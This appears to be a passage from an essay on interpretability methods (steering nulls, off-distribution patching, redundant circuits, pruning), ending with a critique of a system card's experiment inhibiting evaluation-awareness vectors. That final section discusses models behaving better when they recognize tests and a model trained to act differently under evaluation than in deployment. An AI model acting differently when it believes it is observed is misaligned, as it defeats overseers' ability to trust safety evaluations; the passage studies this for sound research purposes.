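With 500 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002. The study has eight main ablation tests and uses the Holm correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. The strictest cutoff is therefore about 0.006, which 500 directions are enough to reach. Forty tests would lower that cutoff to 0.00125, which would require at least 799 directions.

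Comparisons with random directions matter especially for steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream to strengthen or weaken whatever the vector represents. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of an AI assistant's personas, uses steering because ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour the researchers knew it was tied to. One reason they give is that the model can pick up the same information at several tokens, each with its own features. Steering adds signal instead of removing one copy, so a second copy doesn't hide the effect.

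But steering in almost any direction has some effect. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares one steering direction with random directions, all scaled to shift the model's output by the same KL divergence. Random directions nearly at right angles to the tested one produced 26.5% of its effect on average. Directions loosely aligned with it (a cosine of 0.30) produced about 70%, although that figure pools several kinds of direction that also differ in other ways. If steering along Head B's output moved the score by 0.2 logits and steering in random directions moved it by 0.19, the result would not support the claim that Head B has a role.

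### Activations outside their normal range

A patch can also have an effect by putting the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Noising a head gives it a value that it computed on another prompt, but the later layers receive this value together with the current prompt's residual stream, a combination that may never occur otherwise.

Grant and colleagues prove that patching single coordinates will eventually produce activations outside the region that natural activations occupy, unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. For example, if the region is a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, taking the first coordinate from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre.

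They call such a departure harmless if the rest of the network ignores it, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, one that is inactive on natural inputs. One of their small networks assigns an input to a particular class if its score is positive. They take an input that scores 0, from the other class, and add the average difference between the two classes' activations to its activation. The score rises to 0.5, so the patch appears to work, but all of the 0.5 comes from a unit that is off for every natural input in both classes.

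An experimenter who used such a patch to overturn a null result would have found something the model can do but never does. Makelov and colleagues raised the same worry about learned directions.

An experimenter who tests only low context values can also miss the departure. In an extended version of the network, the patched state gives the expected answer until a context value passes 0.75, and then it gives a third answer. Without the patch, the network never gives that answer when the value is below 1. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far patched activations leave the natural range and repeating the patch in different contexts. They acknowledge that keeping the distance small reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

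A patched activation's distance from natural activations is a poor guide to whether a successful patch is misleading. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models that stay inactive on every test prompt, so they could check which successful patches depended on a planted pathway. On a task about gendered pronouns, they scored two distance measures by how often each ranked such a patch as farther from natural activations than a genuine success. Guessing would score 0.5, and the measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the misleading patches were, if anything, closer to natural activations.

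Their alternative restricts each downstream neuron to the range it has on natural runs with the same output, then measures how much of the model's decision disappears. The score was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. In the three larger models, it fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, a case Liu and Chen leave open.

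In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the directions known to carry the signal in that model, about 30% of its successes on subject-verb agreement depended on such neurons. The danger therefore seems greatest when a search optimizes for an effect where simpler patches found none. It's lower for Head A, whose joint effect came from plain noising, but the experimenter could still apply the range test to the 1.30-logit effect.

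A fixed distance threshold can make the problem worse. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance (the distance from the average, measured in units of the usual spread) is above 2. Heads in GPT-2 small have 64 dimensions, and by the library's formula, an ordinary 64-dimensional activation would typically have a distance of about 8. The library then labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is below 10% of the original difference, and pernicious otherwise. It would therefore label a null result from an abnormal patch harmless, and could label a real effect pernicious just because it is large.

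### Whether some misses are acceptable

No search over thousands of components will find everything, but a few misses matter little if they're random. A researcher who wants to know where to start looking can work with an incomplete list.

But the misses won't be random if models store some kinds of information redundantly more often than others, as Mueller suspects. He doesn't measure this, but it fits with what Rushing and Nanda found, which was backups for name movers but apparently not for induction or previous token heads.

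Suppose a circuit contains ten heads that copy names, each with a perfect backup, and ten heads that track positions, with no backups. Noising one head at a time identifies only the position heads, because the backups compensate when a copying head is noised. Repeating the search on new data finds the same ten heads, which seems to confirm the result, but the resulting account of the circuit still omits name copying.

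How many components a search can acceptably miss depends on the claim it is used to support. An incomplete search can support the claim that certain heads matter, but it is poor evidence that the model has no mechanism for a behavior, because a mechanism with backups is the kind the search would miss.

### Why pruning needs less evidence

Somebody who wants to delete Head A to make the model smaller only needs to know that the smaller model still performs well enough, not what Head A does.

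The test should still match the planned change, so the experimenter should delete the head instead of noising it. Null results from separate tests don't justify deleting a group, as A and C show. The safest evidence comes from deleting the whole planned set and testing the model on the tasks it will have to do, including writing answers if that is one of them.

We learn little about a model's mechanism from successfully deleting a component. Mueller cites engineers' ability to prune models without much loss in performance as evidence that redundancy is common, which is close to the opposite of concluding that the deleted parts were idle.

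Deleting a component can also leave the answer unchanged even when no other component compensates. Suppose two components each add 1 to a score on the clean prompt and subtract 2 on the other prompt, and the model answers "yes" if the total is positive. The clean total is 2. Deleting either component leaves 1, so the answer stays "yes". Patching in either component's value from the other prompt gives −1, so the answer changes. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* constructs cases like this, in which patching any one component reverses the decision but deleting any one does not.

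Choosing which layer to edit also needs separate evidence. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* cites work by Hase and colleagues, who found that the layer where patching locates a fact does not predict which layer is best to edit.

### A weak steering effect in a system card

The same questions arise when AI companies use interventions to judge a model's safety. One concern with safety tests is evaluation awareness, because a model that recognizes a test might behave better than it would in real use. For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests published in February 2026, Anthropic's researchers therefore inhibited internal vectors related to evaluation awareness and reran behavioural tests.

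The LessWrong post *avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* quotes the main result, a modest increase in some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes a longer excerpt, which adds that the effects on other evaluations were limited.

The limited effects don't show that the model's behaviour on those other evaluations is independent of whether it recognizes a test. According to thezvi, the steering reduced how often the model mentioned being tested but had little effect on its unspoken awareness. If so, much of what the experimenters wanted to remove was still there. This resembles noising a head with a value close to its original one, so the result, "We detected limited effects of inhibiting these vectors," stays in the first row of the table. Even completely inhibiting these vectors might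 leave the same information available at other tokens.

Other work on evaluation awareness shows that steering can have a large effect. Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add type hints (labels for the kinds of data in a program) to its Python code more often during evaluation than in deployment. Steering with a vector taken from the model before this training made the trained model behave under evaluation as it would in deployment. This is a useful positive control for the method, but it involved a different model and a deliberately trained behaviour, so it doesn't show that steering would expose a subtle dependence in Opus 4.6. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering test awareness significantly affected safety behaviour, but that the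 effect differed between models, so a null result in one model can't be assumed to hold in another.

The modest increase in misuse is a positive result, so it needs different checks. Testing random vectors of the same strength would show how much of the increase comes from disturbing the model. The meaning of the increase is also uncertain, as the card acknowledges. The model may be more willing to assist misuse in real use than the tests suggest. Or considering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognizes misuse. In that case, it would also do this in real use, and the inhibition removed a safeguard it normally has.

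As thezvi remarks, the second reading shouldn't be so difficult to test. One way would be to inhibit the same vectors during misuse attempts that the model has no reason to take for tests. If the vectors help the model recognize misuse, inhibiting them should make it more compliant there too. If they only make it behave better under observation, inhibiting them should change little, but finding little change would be evidence for this only if the experiment could have detected a larger one.
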